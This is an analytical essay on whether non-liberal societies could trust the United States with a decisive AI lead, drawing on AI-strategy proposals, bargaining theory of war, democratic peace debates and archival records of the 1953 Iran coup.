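# What the record of liberal powers toward non-liberal societies says about trusting a liberal state with a decisive AI lead

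## The proposal for a liberal AI lead and the objection from history

Several people who build or write about artificial intelligence argue that liberal democracies, led by the United States, should gain a large and lasting lead in the technology before authoritarian states do. Some add that the leading states should then share the benefits and leave other countries room to run their own affairs. A non-liberal society would have little means of resisting, so a great deal depends on whether it can trust them to do this. One source of evidence is the record of the United States, which has been the strongest liberal state since 1945 and has made many promises to weaker governments in that time. That record includes covert coups, humanitarian interventions, sanctions, wars to remove governments, and explicit guarantees in return for disarmament.

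### What the proposals promise

Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He credits the name to a forthcoming paper from RAND, a policy research institute. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies secures the AI supply chain, builds quickly, and keeps chips and chip-making equipment away from its adversaries. Its lead in AI gives it military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is a share in the benefits of powerful AI, offered to more and more countries "in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy". He likens this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As the coalition grows, the holdouts become isolated, until even the worst of them are better off giving up the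 contest than fighting a superior enemy. Democracies might then turn a temporary lead into a durable one, creating an "eternal 1991", named after the year the Soviet Union dissolved and left the United States without an equal.

Amodei's chapter on peace and governance contains no pledge to stay out of other countries' politics, and much of it favors influencing them. He wants democracies to have the upper hand partly so that they can prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian states. He expects them to open channels of information that autocracies cannot block, though he thinks propaganda is probably unnecessary. He also imagines every dissident carrying an AI with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Milošević government in Serbia. He comes closest to setting a limit in an earlier chapter on poor countries, where he asks how their governments might adopt AI economic planning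 consistently with self-determination, and doubts that it is ethical to coerce people who refuse the technology. But those remarks concern growth and medicine. On political order, he proposes a bargain backed by force and says that getting the balance right will take "extraordinarily wise decisions".

Leopold Aschenbrenner comes much closer to a promise in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the 165-page monograph he self-published in June 2024 (Fortune, 2025). He had worked at OpenAI on controlling superhuman AI, and Lawfare noted at the time that he was raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis. In his plan, the United States would first pull so far ahead that everyone could see it would win, and only then offer China and other adversaries a deal. It would guarantee noninterference in their affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence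 (AI far beyond human ability) if they accepted nonproliferation and safety rules. His precedent is the nuclear order, in which America helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology in return for a commitment not to build weapons, and backed the arrangement with its military power.

Aschenbrenner does not define "noninterference", so it is unclear whether it rules out inspecting Chinese data centres or, as Amodei favours, beaming uncensored news to Chinese citizens. Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world, which is hard to do without interfering in other countries. He does see a danger on his own side, writing that anyone who holds superintelligence will find it hard to resist the "terrible temptation" to crush opposition and lock in a grand plan. He hopes that Americans will rely instead on the wisdom of the Framers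 of their constitution. The Framers' checks mostly protect people who live under American government, but the historical record shows how far they have also protected foreigners.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) gives more space to the danger from democracies. It ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power, with the Chinese Communist Party first and "democracies competitive in AI" second, ahead of other autocracies with large data centres and AI companies such as his own. Amodei reasons that a democracy's safeguards against its own army and intelligence services depend partly on how many people must cooperate in an abuse, and AI tools need very few operators. He adds that some of these safeguards are already eroding. He argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

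Nearly all the limits he sets apply to what democracies do at home. His two "bright red lines" forbid domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. Abroad, he supports helping democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he wants a predominant coalition to contain autocracies and curb their abuses of AI. He also proposes an international taboo under which mass surveillance, mass propaganda and certain offensive uses of autonomous weapons might count as crimes against humanity. This would protect foreigners if it also bound the states that set it. But he raises, without quite adopting, the stronger view that after powerful AI, autocracy is no longer a form of government that people can accept. A state that held this view could hardly promise to leave autocracies alone for long.

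Later texts from Anthropic and Amodei follow the same pattern. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) seeks a lead of 12 to 24 months over China so that democracies can obtain "favorable terms" from authoritarian states, though it also expresses hope for peaceful relations. A month later Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that each nation in the coalition would retain "full authority over its own affairs". This assurance applies only to members, which must first reject AI-powered repression. Countries outside would face rising costs, and the coalition could "contain and outcompete" those that stayed repressive. His proposed ban on fully autonomous weapons covers only domestic use, and he sees a legitimate case for using them against foreign adversaries. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* called the alliance "Cold War logic in AI clothing",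 which seems a fair description of its structure.

Another country would have to rely on a promise that only governments, chiefly the US government, could make and that later governments would have to keep. Amodei and Aschenbrenner could not make that promise themselves, so their good faith, which there is no need to doubt, gives other countries little assurance.

### The objection

The objection from history is made on behalf of the weaker party. Once a liberal state has a decisive lead, a non-liberal society can no longer defend itself or retaliate, so it must rely mostly on that state's promise not to coerce it. Liberal states have made promises before to governments they disliked and could overpower, and there is a public record of what happened to those promises. A cautious reader in Tehran or Hanoi has some reason to accept the offer if liberal states usually kept their promises, and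 reason to refuse if they broke them whenever keeping them became inconvenient.

Aschenbrenner can hardly object to using history to predict how a state will use its power, because he does this with China. He says he does not know the Chinese leadership's intentions and that, even with superintelligence, it might behave responsibly and leave others alone. But he is unwilling to rely on that, because "the history of dictators of their ilk is not pretty". A Chinese official is entitled to draw the same kind of inference from American history, though the result may well be more favorable to the Americans.

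His deal also works only if rivals believe it. He wants to offer it to head off a standoff or a last-ditch military attempt to sabotage the Western projects, and elsewhere in the chapter he warns that the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous" while the race is open. A rival that thinks the guarantee worthless, and so cannot safely stop racing, has every reason to strike before the lead becomes irreversible. Distrust would therefore endanger the United States as well as the rival, so even people with no sympathy for non-liberal governments should care how American promises look to them. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* bases its critique of Amodei on a related mechanism, the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for defence look like aggression to another, which arms in response, and both end up less safe.

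Amodei uses 1991 for its hopeful associations, but that year also began the period in which a liberal power came closest to the position that he and Aschenbrenner want it to hold. If the aim is to make that position permanent, the way the United States used it the first time is about the nearest evidence available. Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead comes from the same year. In the Gulf War, a coalition with a 20 to 30 year advantage in military technology destroyed the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He uses the war to show what such a lead can do in battle, but the objection concerns what happened afterward. Iraq spent the rest of the decade under sanctions, and in 2003 the United States invaded it and removed its government.

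The objection does not show that a Chinese lead would be better, and someone who accepts all of it could still think an American lead the least bad outcome. It concerns what a non-liberal people has reason to believe. It does not settle whether a decisive lead would strengthen or weaken the motives for restraint, or how much weight past conduct deserves in a situation with no close precedent.

### Terms

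A *liberal power* is a state with competitive elections, civil liberties and legal limits on government. A *liberal hegemon* is a liberal power that also dominates the international order, as the United States has since 1945. "Liberal" here refers only to a state's institutions at home, because including its conduct abroad in the definition would assume an answer to the question this report examines.

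A *non-liberal society* is a people whose political institutions or dominant public values are not liberal. China and the Gulf monarchies qualify, and a country with real elections whose majority wants religious law might too. The term refers to societies rather than governments because a people and their government may want different things.

A *promise of restraint* is a commitment not to use force, subversion or economic coercion beyond stated limits. It may appear in a treaty, a mandate for the use of force, or a public or private statement. When a liberal power makes one to a particular state, often in return for a concession such as disarmament, it is usually called an *assurance*.

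A *decisive AI lead* is an advantage in AI large enough for one state to prevail over all others and keep that position. The technical literature calls this a "decisive strategic advantage". Experts disagree about whether one is possible. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts their views into three camps. The "dominance" camp holds that AI will at some point take over AI research, so that even a small lead will grow until rivals cannot close it, and the leader can then easily neutralise its opponents. The "extinction" camp largely agrees about how fast AI will advance but expects humans to lose control of the systems and die out, leaving no state to hold the lead or keep its promises. The "replacement" camp expects AI to automate much human work without enabling any one country to prevail over the rest.

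Supporters of an American lead differ on how decisive it would be. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months might be enough, even against a nuclear-armed rival. Anthropic put the American lead in May 2026 at several months or more, and described an ongoing contest, rejecting the idea of a race with a finish line. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, argues that the entente strategy is against American security interests regardless of one's ethics, and reports that some people privately call it "hegemony". If the lead turned out not to be decisive, the United States would remain a strong state among others, and its past conduct would be a more direct guide to its behavior than under a decisive lead.

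### A test for promises

Complaints about American foreign policy are easy to collect, but many have nothing to do with promises. Finding out whether a state keeps its word requires asking the same questions about every case.

1. Was there a promise? General talk of respect for sovereignty is too vague to break. There has to be a text, or a reliable account of spoken words, with limits that an outsider could check.
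2. To whom? The answer may be the government concerned, its people, an ally, or other states that agreed to a limited use of force.
3. On what conditions? Most assurances ask for something in return, such as giving up a weapons programme or admitting inspectors.
4. Did the promiser keep it? A promise is broken if the promiser does what it undertook not to do while the other side is meeting the conditions. If the other side defaults first, the promise lapses. A state that leaves an agreement through its exit clause breaks no promise either, though its partner may already have handed over something it cannot get back.
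5. What ended it? A new administration may have had other aims, or the promiser may have grown strong enough to do without the bargain. This bears heavily on AI, because an "eternal" arrangement would have to survive every future American election.

Aschenbrenner's deal does reasonably well on the first three questions. It would include a promise to China and other adversaries, conditional on nonproliferation and safety norms. But he doesn't say who would judge whether China had met those conditions, and if the stronger party is the judge, it can declare the promise lapsed whenever it likes. The coalition in Amodei's June 2026 essay fails the first question for outsiders, because it could deny an outside country chips or work to weaken that country's government without breaking any promise.

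That last case shows why broken promises and harmful acts should be judged separately. When a state does terrible damage to a country to which it promised nothing, the damage is good evidence of how the state behaves when nothing binds it, but poor evidence of whether it keeps its promises. If most of the harm in the record fell on countries that had no assurance, a firm and detailed one might be very valuable to a non-liberal society facing an AI hegemon. But if the harm came despite assurances, drafting better ones will not help much.

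A government's distrust also needs to be distinguished from its people's. Rulers may fear an American promise because they fear losing power. Amodei says in his January 2026 essay that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI repression and have no voice in what it does. Some of them might welcome the interference that their leaders dread. A guarantee of noninterference like Aschenbrenner's would go to the leaders, and a dissident or a Uyghur detainee could reasonably see it as abandonment. A population can also distrust the United States more than its rulers do, because the rulers have a private understanding with Washington and the population remembers a war or a coup. Official statements are therefore weak evidence of what a people believes.

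## Theories of why liberal states keep or break promises to non-liberal ones

A government can promise restraint in good faith and still want to break its word ten years later, because it has grown stronger or different people are in charge. Political scientists call this the commitment problem, and it affects dictatorships and democracies alike. Some theorists think liberal institutions ease the problem, while others think they do so only between liberal states, which would give a non-liberal society little protection.

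### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon tries to explain why states fight even though war destroys part of what they are fighting over. Because of that loss, some settlement should always leave both sides better off than a war would. States may miss it because each hides its true strength and resolve in order to bargain better. But even two states that know everything about each other can fail to settle if nobody can enforce the settlement and one of them will later gain by breaking it. This distrust comes from their situation, and it can arise even if neither state is bent on conquest and their aims never change.

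Suppose two states share 100 units of something valuable every year, and one of them is about to grow much stronger. It promises always to leave the other 50. Once it has grown, it could take 90 and use up 10 in doing so, which nets it 80 a year instead of the 50 it gets by keeping its word. Since it gains 30 a year by breaking the promise, it will keep its word only if it would otherwise lose more than 30 in some other way, such as by angering voters or losing allies. The weaker state can work this out too, and if it sees no such losses for the stronger state, it should expect to end up with 10.

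A weaker state that expects the promise to be broken has a reason to fight early. Suppose the two states agree to split 100 units a year evenly for ten years, but power shifts after the first year. If the weaker state fights now, it has a 40% chance of winning all 1,000 units and each side loses 150 in the war, so it can expect 400 minus 150, or 250. If it waits, it gets 50 this year and 10 in each of the next nine, or 140 in total. Even if the rising state gives up its whole share this year, that total only reaches 190. If the promise held, each state would get 500, which is more than either can expect from a war (250 for the weaker state and 450 for the rising one). But nothing the weaker state offers now can secure that outcome, because it depends on what the rising state will want to do from the second year onward.

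In Fearon's own model the game has no last year, and the declining state attacks whenever

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c_B(1-\delta)^2$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rising state's chances of winning a war before and after it grows, $c_B$ is the damage a war does to the declining state, and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight both states give to the future. The closer $\delta$ is to 1, the smaller the right-hand side, so a very patient state would fight over even a modest expected decline. That seems too strong, and it follows from counting the damage of war only once while the benefits continue forever, which makes the damage negligible by comparison for a very patient state.

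Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, avoids this by assuming that war destroys a fixed share, $d$, of what is at stake. If both states are patient, the declining one is then sure to fight when $\Delta(1-d) > d$, where $\Delta$ is the rise in its rival's chance of winning. If a war would destroy a fifth of everything in dispute, the condition holds when the rival's chance of winning rises by more than 25 percentage points. Powell shows that the same condition explains several kinds of war that look unrelated, and that the danger in each comes from large, rapid shifts in power. He also describes how a state that promises, while weak, to make concessions over many years reneges on whatever it still owes if it becomes strong enough.

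According to Fearon, a declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown, more than because it fears a future attack. A much stronger liberal power might likewise make demands that a non-liberal society can no longer refuse, without ever invading it.

Some concessions make a promise less credible because they shift power to the state that made it. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns believed he would use them to press for more, and the result was a costly war that, on Fearon's reading, both sides wanted to avoid. His argument concerns territory, but it applies equally well to weapons. A government that disarms in return for an assurance removes one of the other side's reasons to keep it.

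The prospect of future dealings does not always make states keep their promises either. Fearon imagines two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Neither can deter a betrayal by threatening to retaliate, because the one betrayed would be dead. Concern for its reputation for honesty can restrain a state only if the victim survives to retaliate, or if others whose cooperation the state needs are watching.

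This logic does not imply that most power shifts end in war. Fearon doubts that it produced the First World War by itself, though it made Berlin much more willing to risk war, and *War Is in the Error Term* argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war. A rising state can also give away some of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. Fearon interprets this as a way to remove the motive for attacking the states that had gained. His examples include tsarist Russia and Stalin as well as modern democracies. If liberal institutions make a difference, they must either raise what a state loses by breaking a promise above the 30 in the example or reduce what it gains.

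### The case for liberal reliability

Elected leaders who break their word risk political punishment at home, to which secure dictators are less exposed. Fearon lists several ways to make an announcement believable, including mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties and creating "audience costs", the political damage a leader suffers at home if the announcement proves false. Audience costs require an audience that can punish the leader, so in an earlier article (1994) he suggested that democracies should find it easier to show that they mean what they say. Kenneth Schultz's *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001) added that an opposition party would gain from exposing a bluff, so foreigners have more reason to take a government's threat seriously when the opposition supports it.

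Charles Lipson extended this reasoning to agreements in *Reliable Partners* (2003). Open debate makes it hard for a democracy to sign a treaty it secretly intends to break, and constitutional procedures carry treaties over from one government to the next. But Lipson mainly wanted to explain why democracies keep the peace with each other, and his explanation relied on both sides having these features. A dictatorship can observe a democracy's debates, but it can't offer the same openness in return, so the democracy has less reason to trust the bargain.

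A bigger difficulty is that most of the work on audience costs is about threats, and voters may react quite differently to a promise of restraint. A president who backs down after threatening war looks weak, but one who topples a foreign autocrat after promising to leave him alone may look strong. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure adversaries alarmed by its AI development. They doubt that American voters would want to punish leaders for breaking promises to foreign adversaries, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. In the example, the penalty from voters could easily fall short of 30, and voters might reward the leader for breaking the promise if the target were unpopular enough.

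Patell and Guest also separate two reasons why a state's restraint today may be a poor guide to how it will act later. In a *power shift*, the state grows so strong that penalties that once deterred it no longer do. In a *type shift*, its leaders or their aims change. An aggressive government can make the same promise as a peaceful one and wait until it is strong enough to break it, so the promise is weak evidence of its intentions unless breaking it would leave even an aggressive government worse off. Elections only partly solve this problem, because voters can remove a leader who breaks promises but can also replace the leader who made a promise with one who campaigned against it.

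Domestic competition can create a motive for war. Powell models a country with two factions, where the one in office decides whether to fight. If victory would improve its chances of staying in office, it may choose war even though the country as a whole would gain more from a settlement. The other faction could prevent this by promising it a generous share of the gains from peace, but nothing would force that faction to keep the promise once it took office. The factions could be rival generals as easily as political parties, so the model gives no reason to think democracies are worse than other states, but it does show that leaders who answer to someone at home will not always prefer to keep a bargain.

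The audience must also know what its leaders are doing. Potter and Baum analysed 35 years of international military disputes and found that democracies' threats gain credibility only when the country has both widespread, effective media and a robust opposition. Where either is missing, leaders can fail to follow through with little fear of the voters. The United States has both, which should make its promises more credible when they are made and carried out in public. But journalists and opposition politicians cannot punish a breach they never hear about, and covert operations are designed to keep them from finding out.

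Other researchers have questioned whether democracies are more credible than other states. Earlier studies had found that democracies' threats worked better. Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, reexamined the data sets behind this finding and found that they contained few successful threats by democracies. When they used data collected specifically on coercive threats, democracies did no better than other states. This result seriously undermines the general theory, but it is weaker evidence about promises of restraint, because a threat can fail for many reasons, including a target that believes it and resists anyway.

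A 2003 article by Brett Ashley Leeds came closer to testing promises by examining whether states honored their alliances when war came. In cases from 1816 to 1944, democracies broke their alliance treaties less often than other states did, but major powers broke them more often. Violations were also more likely when a state's power or political institutions had changed since it signed, much as the commitment problem would suggest. The United States since 1945 has been both a democracy and the greatest of the major powers, so the first finding suggests it would be more likely to keep its treaties and the second suggests it would be less likely. How well a state keeps promises to help allies may also differ from how well it keeps promises to spare adversaries.

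John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) describes a restraint that depends less on voters. He studied the settlements that followed great wars, above all those of 1815, 1919 and 1945, and argued that a state that emerges far ahead of the others knows its advantage will fade. It can therefore gain by joining institutions early that limit what it may do and give weaker states a voice. In return, those states accept an order that will keep serving its interests after its power has declined. Democracies can make this bargain more convincingly because their partners can watch them make decisions and lobby to change them. In the example, the stronger state settles for 50 because willing partners take less effort to manage than coerced ones, and because it may one day be the weaker party.

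The main evidence for Ikenberry's theory is American policy toward Western Europe and Japan after 1945, when the United States accepted lasting commitments to countries it could have dominated. These countries were already democracies or became democracies with American help. Non-liberal states had far less influence in Washington, though many belonged to the United Nations, whose charter forbids members to use force against one another's political independence. We can't tell from the European case whether such a rule restrains the strongest member when no liberal ally is at risk. The motive Ikenberry describes also depends on expecting to decline, so a lead that looked permanent would weaken it.

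### The case that reliability stops at the liberal border

Michael Doyle is best known for the claim that liberal states have made a lasting peace with each other. In *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs, Part 2* (1983), he argues that the qualities behind this peace can worsen conflict with non-liberal states. He uses David Hume's phrase "imprudent vehemence" for the result, which includes crusades against strong rivals and failed interventions in weak countries.

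Liberals believe a state earns the right to be left alone by representing free individuals, so a government that coerces its own people has no such right. They also tend to assume that such a government will be aggressive abroad. Doyle quotes Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state for most of the Second World War, as saying of fascist states that "their very nature requires them to be aggressive." Anyone who believes this about a government will take its refusal to negotiate as proof of bad intentions and its willingness to negotiate as a trap. Trade does little to soften the relationship because security worries limit it, so a single quarrel can define the whole relationship. Representative government also gives lobbies and campaigning politicians a way to keep the quarrel going.

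This last point turns part of Lipson's argument around. The openness that is supposed to make a democracy reliable made the United States an erratic partner for communist Yugoslavia, even though it wanted to help. After the Soviet bloc expelled Yugoslavia in 1948, the United States rescued it from a Soviet embargo with trade and loans, which made obvious strategic sense. Yet in 1959 Yugoslavia was still on the American list of "Captive Nations", and in 1962 it failed to secure normal trade terms under a new trade law. Doyle reports that George Kennan, then the American ambassador there, blamed ideological anticommunism and the openness of the American system to lobbies.

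Doyle thinks the record toward weak countries is in many respects worse, "for here power is added to confusion". Liberals believe that states should be free from interference and also that individuals have rights no state may violate. These beliefs conflict when a state is a dictatorship. Liberal policy then swings between them, but more often toward intervention, because liberals already doubt the dictatorship's legitimacy. John Stuart Mill made this reasoning explicit when he wrote that "barbarous" nations lacked the rights of civilised ones because they could not reciprocate. Kant had rejected conquest in such cases, but liberal states have often followed Mill.

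Sometimes the arrangement itself includes the exception. After the war with Spain in 1898, the Platt Amendment gave the United States the right to intervene in Cuba "for the preservation of Cuban independence" and to maintain a government that protected life, property and liberty. An American intervention on those grounds therefore would not have broken a promise.

According to Doyle, the two main kinds of American liberal intervene for different reasons. Conservative liberals see communists as enemies of both property and liberty and will support a friendly dictator against them. He gives the American interventions against Mossadegh in Iran, Arbenz in Guatemala, Allende in Chile and the Sandinistas in Nicaragua as examples. Welfare liberals have more sympathy for social reform, but this can draw them into larger interventions in search of a democratic left that may barely exist. When an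 intervention goes badly, the public loses patience, and the state may neglect commitments it ought to keep. Allied dictators such as the Shah of Iran found they couldn't count on American support either.

Doyle counts Germany and Japan after 1945 as striking successes for liberal states, along with the long covert funding of liberal parties in Italy, though he attributes these to special circumstances, such as a liberal majority that dictators had temporarily suppressed. He also cites a statistical study by R. J. Rummel, who found that "libertarian" states were the least likely to engage in conflict of any kind between 1946 and 1980. Doyle disagrees because he looks back to the 1790s, a period that includes liberal imperialism. Rummel's shorter period is more relevant to judging the United States since 1945, so his finding deserves some weight.

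The obvious rival explanation for the Cold War interventions is competition with the Soviet Union, since any great power in America's position might have done much the same. Doyle replies that the United States justified its interventions as a defence of freedom and private enterprise, but this is weak evidence because governments usually give noble reasons for what they do. His better argument is that several of the interventions were strategic mistakes that pushed China, Vietnam and Angola closer to Moscow, though a state pursuing strategic aims can also make mistakes. Doyle concedes that liberal and strategic motives "cannot be clearly separated" while a liberal superpower faces a communist one. He adds that the United States did not intervene over the oil embargo of 1973–74, although he considers it the most serious harm to American economic interests since the Second World War. In that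 case both strategy and liberal opinion favoured restraint.

In *Liberal internationalism*, a later essay, *Liberal internationalism* keeps to this mixed verdict, describing liberal states as peaceful but "also prone to make war".

American covert action against elected governments during the Cold War is a problem for every theory of liberal restraint, because other democracies should be the states safest from a liberal power. In *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory*, Rosato (2003) uses it as part of his evidence that democracies do not reliably apply their domestic norms abroad and do not trust or respect one another when their interests clash. He also denies that elected leaders are especially accountable to voters who want peace. If he is right, domestic audiences constrain leaders much less than the theory of audience costs requires.

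According to *Democracy, Foreign Forces, and War*, defenders of the theory have replied that the targets were not stable, long-term democracies, that covert action falls short of war as scholars usually define it, and that secrecy kept liberal norms and institutions from restraining governments. These replies may preserve the claim that democracies do not fight wars with each other, but they give no reassurance to a non-liberal society, which by definition is not a stable liberal democracy. And if secrecy disables liberal restraint, a government can escape that restraint by acting covertly.

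*Covert Operations, Wars, Detainee Destinations, and the Psychology of Democratic Peace* treats covert force as something democratic peace theory should predict. Open aggression against another democracy would look illegitimate to the public, so a democracy that wants to attack one does it secretly. It seems to follow that non-liberal countries have less protection from open attack, since the public is less likely to object. Downes and Lilley (2010), in *Overt Peace, Covert War?*, point out that the same covert operation may contradict one theory of the democratic peace but not another.

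Slantchev, Alexandrova and Gartzke (2005), in *Probabilistic Causality, Selection Bias, and the Logic of the Democratic Peace*, object to Rosato's method because most theories of the democratic peace claim only that democracy makes war less likely. A few exceptions can't refute such theories, and careless case selection can produce misleading examples. Similarly, a handful of famous coups can't show that liberal promises are worthless. That would require a base rate, meaning how often promises failed in a defined set of comparable cases.

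The dispute continued in 2015, when Duck of Minerva's *Debating Covert Intervention and the Democratic Peace* introduced an exchange between Michael Poznansky and Tarak Barkawi. Poznansky had argued that democracies intervene covertly against elected governments when they expect democracy there to decay. On his account, an elected government's protection from covert intervention depends on whether Washington expects democracy in that country to last, and the country has no say in that forecast.

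Michael Desch and John Mearsheimer argue that liberalism's ambitions make liberal states dangerous to non-liberal ones. In "America's Liberal Illiberalism" (2007), Desch argued that Americans' belief in the universal validity of their values leads them to see non-liberal states as threats and to try to remake them. Mearsheimer's *The Great Delusion* (2018) argues that a liberal great power has to attend to the balance of power when it has a serious rival, but is otherwise free to spread its system by force, as he thinks the United States tried to do after the Cold War. He would therefore expect the least restraint when the liberal state's lead is greatest, which is nearly the opposite of what Ikenberry would predict for a state that sees its lead as temporary.

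Mearsheimer's theory fits the 2003 invasion of Iraq better than it fits the coups of the 1950s, when the United States had a powerful rival. He can attribute the coups to that rivalry, but his theory will be hard to prove wrong if he explains interventions by rivalry whenever there is a rival and by ideology otherwise. Comparing liberal powers with illiberal ones in similar positions is a fairer test, because only the liberal powers should crusade if his theory is right.

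The theories have different implications for the four main kinds of American conduct since 1945:

| Theory | Covert coups | Interventions | Sanctions | Assurances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment problem (Fearon, Powell) | More likely when the target is weak and success looks cheap | More likely after a large shift in power | Demands grow as the target weakens | Last only while breaking them costs more than it gains |
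| Audience costs (Schultz, Lipson) | Little restraint while the secret holds | Leaders keep to limits that they announced publicly | Relief follows if leaders promised it publicly | Public promises hold better than private ones |
| Institutional self-binding (Ikenberry) | Rare against partners in shared institutions | The leading state seeks a mandate and stays within it | Shared institutions set and lift them | Hold best inside institutions, while the leader expects to decline |
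| Liberal imprudence (Doyle) | Common against weak governments that look communist | Ambitious aims, then frustrated withdrawal | Hostility to the regime outlasts the original dispute | Fragile, because liberals doubt the partner's legitimacy |
| Liberal crusading (Desch, Mearsheimer) | Driven by rivalry while a rival exists | Most ambitious when no rival exists | Aim at changing the regime | Weakest when the lead is greatest |

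## What declassified archives show about Cold War coups

People who run secret operations write things to each other that their government would never say in public, and some of those papers are declassified decades later. American agencies have released thousands of pages on operations in Iran in 1953, Guatemala in 1954 and Chile from 1970 to 1973. In each case, the target had taken office by constitutional means, and the United States had already signed promises that were hard to reconcile with the operation.

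### The promises in force

The ban on force in Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter applies clearly to invasions but less clearly to coups carried out with bribes and newspaper articles.

The 1948 charter of the Organization of American States leaves fewer gaps. Article 15 denies every state the right to intervene, "directly or indirectly, for any reason whatever", in another's affairs, whether by armed force or other interference. Article 16 bans economic and political coercion, and in Article 18 members renounce force except in self-defence. The charter also commits members to representative democracy, but "for any reason whatever" seems to rule out intervening to support it. Article 19 exempts measures taken to keep the peace under existing treaties.

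The United States ratified this charter in 1951 and Chile in 1953. Guatemala appears to have ratified it in 1955, so on a strict legal reading the United States was arguably not yet bound by this promise to Guatemala in 1954. But it had already accepted a very similar ban in a 1936 inter-American protocol. For Iran, the relevant commitments were the UN Charter and a 1943 declaration in which Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin expressed a desire to maintain the country's independence and sovereignty.

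The United States made none of these promises in return for a concession from the country concerned, so they are better evidence about general rules than about negotiated bargains.

### Iran, 1953

Mohammad Mossadegh became prime minister in 1951, after nationalists in the Iranian parliament, the Majlis, nominated him. He nationalised the oil industry, which a British company had run. Informed Comment (2021) disputes the historian Ray Takeyh's claim that the shah appointed Mossadegh and nobody elected him, pointing out that a majority of the Majlis had voted for him. In a constitutional monarchy, parliament can vote for a prime minister whom the monarch then appoints. Mossadegh's legal position was weaker by August 1953, when he was ruling with emergency powers and had just moved to dissolve parliament after a referendum without a secret ballot, but the Americans had already been planning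 to remove him for months.

In late 1952 the British asked for American help with a coup against Mossadegh, and the Truman administration refused. The objections Brew found in the files were practical (*The Collapse Narrative*, 2019). Walter Bedell Smith, the CIA director, thought the British might overthrow Mossadegh but would never keep their own man in power. Officials also feared that a hardline cleric, Ayatollah Kashani, would succeed him. The refusal showed some restraint, but it depended on the plan looking unlikely to work.

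Eisenhower, too, took office without having settled on a coup. On 4 March 1953 he told his National Security Council that if he had $500 million to spend in secret, he would give Iran $100 million of it. A week later he doubted that any agreement with Mossadegh would be worth anything. On 4 April the CIA's new director, Allen Dulles, approved $1 million for use "in any way that would bring about the fall of Mossadeq", according to the agency's secret history of 1954, which Iran Online reproduces. The policy had reversed in a month, and Mossadegh had no way of knowing. Some State Department officials did not know either, and kept proposing approaches to him after the operation had begun.

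According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1953 Overthrow of Iranian Prime Minister Mohammad Mosaddeq*, the plan was to pay journalists, clerics and politicians to call Mossadegh corrupt and power-hungry. Hired gangs would attack public figures so that people would suspect him of attacking his critics. General Fazlollah Zahedi would then take power. The first attempt, on 15 August, failed. Mossadegh made dozens of arrests and the shah fled to Baghdad. Foreign Policy's *64 Years Later, CIA Finally Releases Details of Iranian Coup* reports that on 18 August CIA headquarters cabled that the operation had "been tried and failed" and told its station to avoid anything traceable to the United States. The next day, crowds and army units loyal to the shah and Zahedi captured the prime minister.

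Historians disagree about how much of that second day was the CIA's work. Takeyh calls the agency "complicit" but its role "exaggerated" (quoted in Mosaic's *A New Book Debunks the Myth That Blames the U.S*, 2021), and credits Iranians with the essential steps. Brew lists others who play down the foreign role, including Darioush Bayandor and Steven Simon, and points to a detailed reply by Fakhreddin Azimi. Brew himself thinks the coup would have been impossible without the two intelligence services. Malcolm Byrne, writing for the National Security Archive (2014), a research institute that collects declassified records, thinks both the CIA and Iranians were critical to the coup. He cites a pro-Zahedi newspaper's estimate of only 7,000 demonstrators, which makes a spontaneous national rising hard to believe. He also notes that the shah, even after fleeing, planned to consult an American friend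 before his next step.

This dispute matters a great deal for Iranian history but less for judging American promises, because even if Takeyh is right about the second day, the United States had tried to overthrow the government four days earlier.

From the files, Brew concludes that American officials feared a vaguely defined "collapse" in Iran and assumed that Iranians could not run their own economy without foreign help. He also finds that American intelligence did not regard a communist takeover as imminent, and that the big oil companies did not need Iranian oil because the market was glutted. One influential adviser, the former oil executive Max Thornburg, argued that countries like Iran needed a stable government devoted to their welfare, but not necessarily a democratic one. This is close to Mill's view of "barbarous" nations. After the coup, the United States used aid to push Zahedi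 into an agreement that largely reversed nationalisation and gave American companies 40% of the consortium controlling Iran's oil.

American officials began hiding their role in the coup immediately. The ambassador in Baghdad advised the shah never to mention foreign involvement. Loy Henderson, the ambassador in Tehran, wrote to Washington of an "unfortunate" impression that the United States had helped overthrow Mossadegh, though he knew that it had. The State Department declined to comment officially. It drafted a statement promising to respect Iranians' sensitivity about outside intervention but never released it, according to *What the U.S. Has Always Wished For Iran*, a page on a website devoted to Mossadegh. Eisenhower wrote in his diary in October that if the truth came out, the United States would be embarrassed in the region and its chances of doing anything similar again "would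 almost totally disappear". He expected a penalty for exposure, as theories of reputation would predict, but secrecy allowed him to avoid it.

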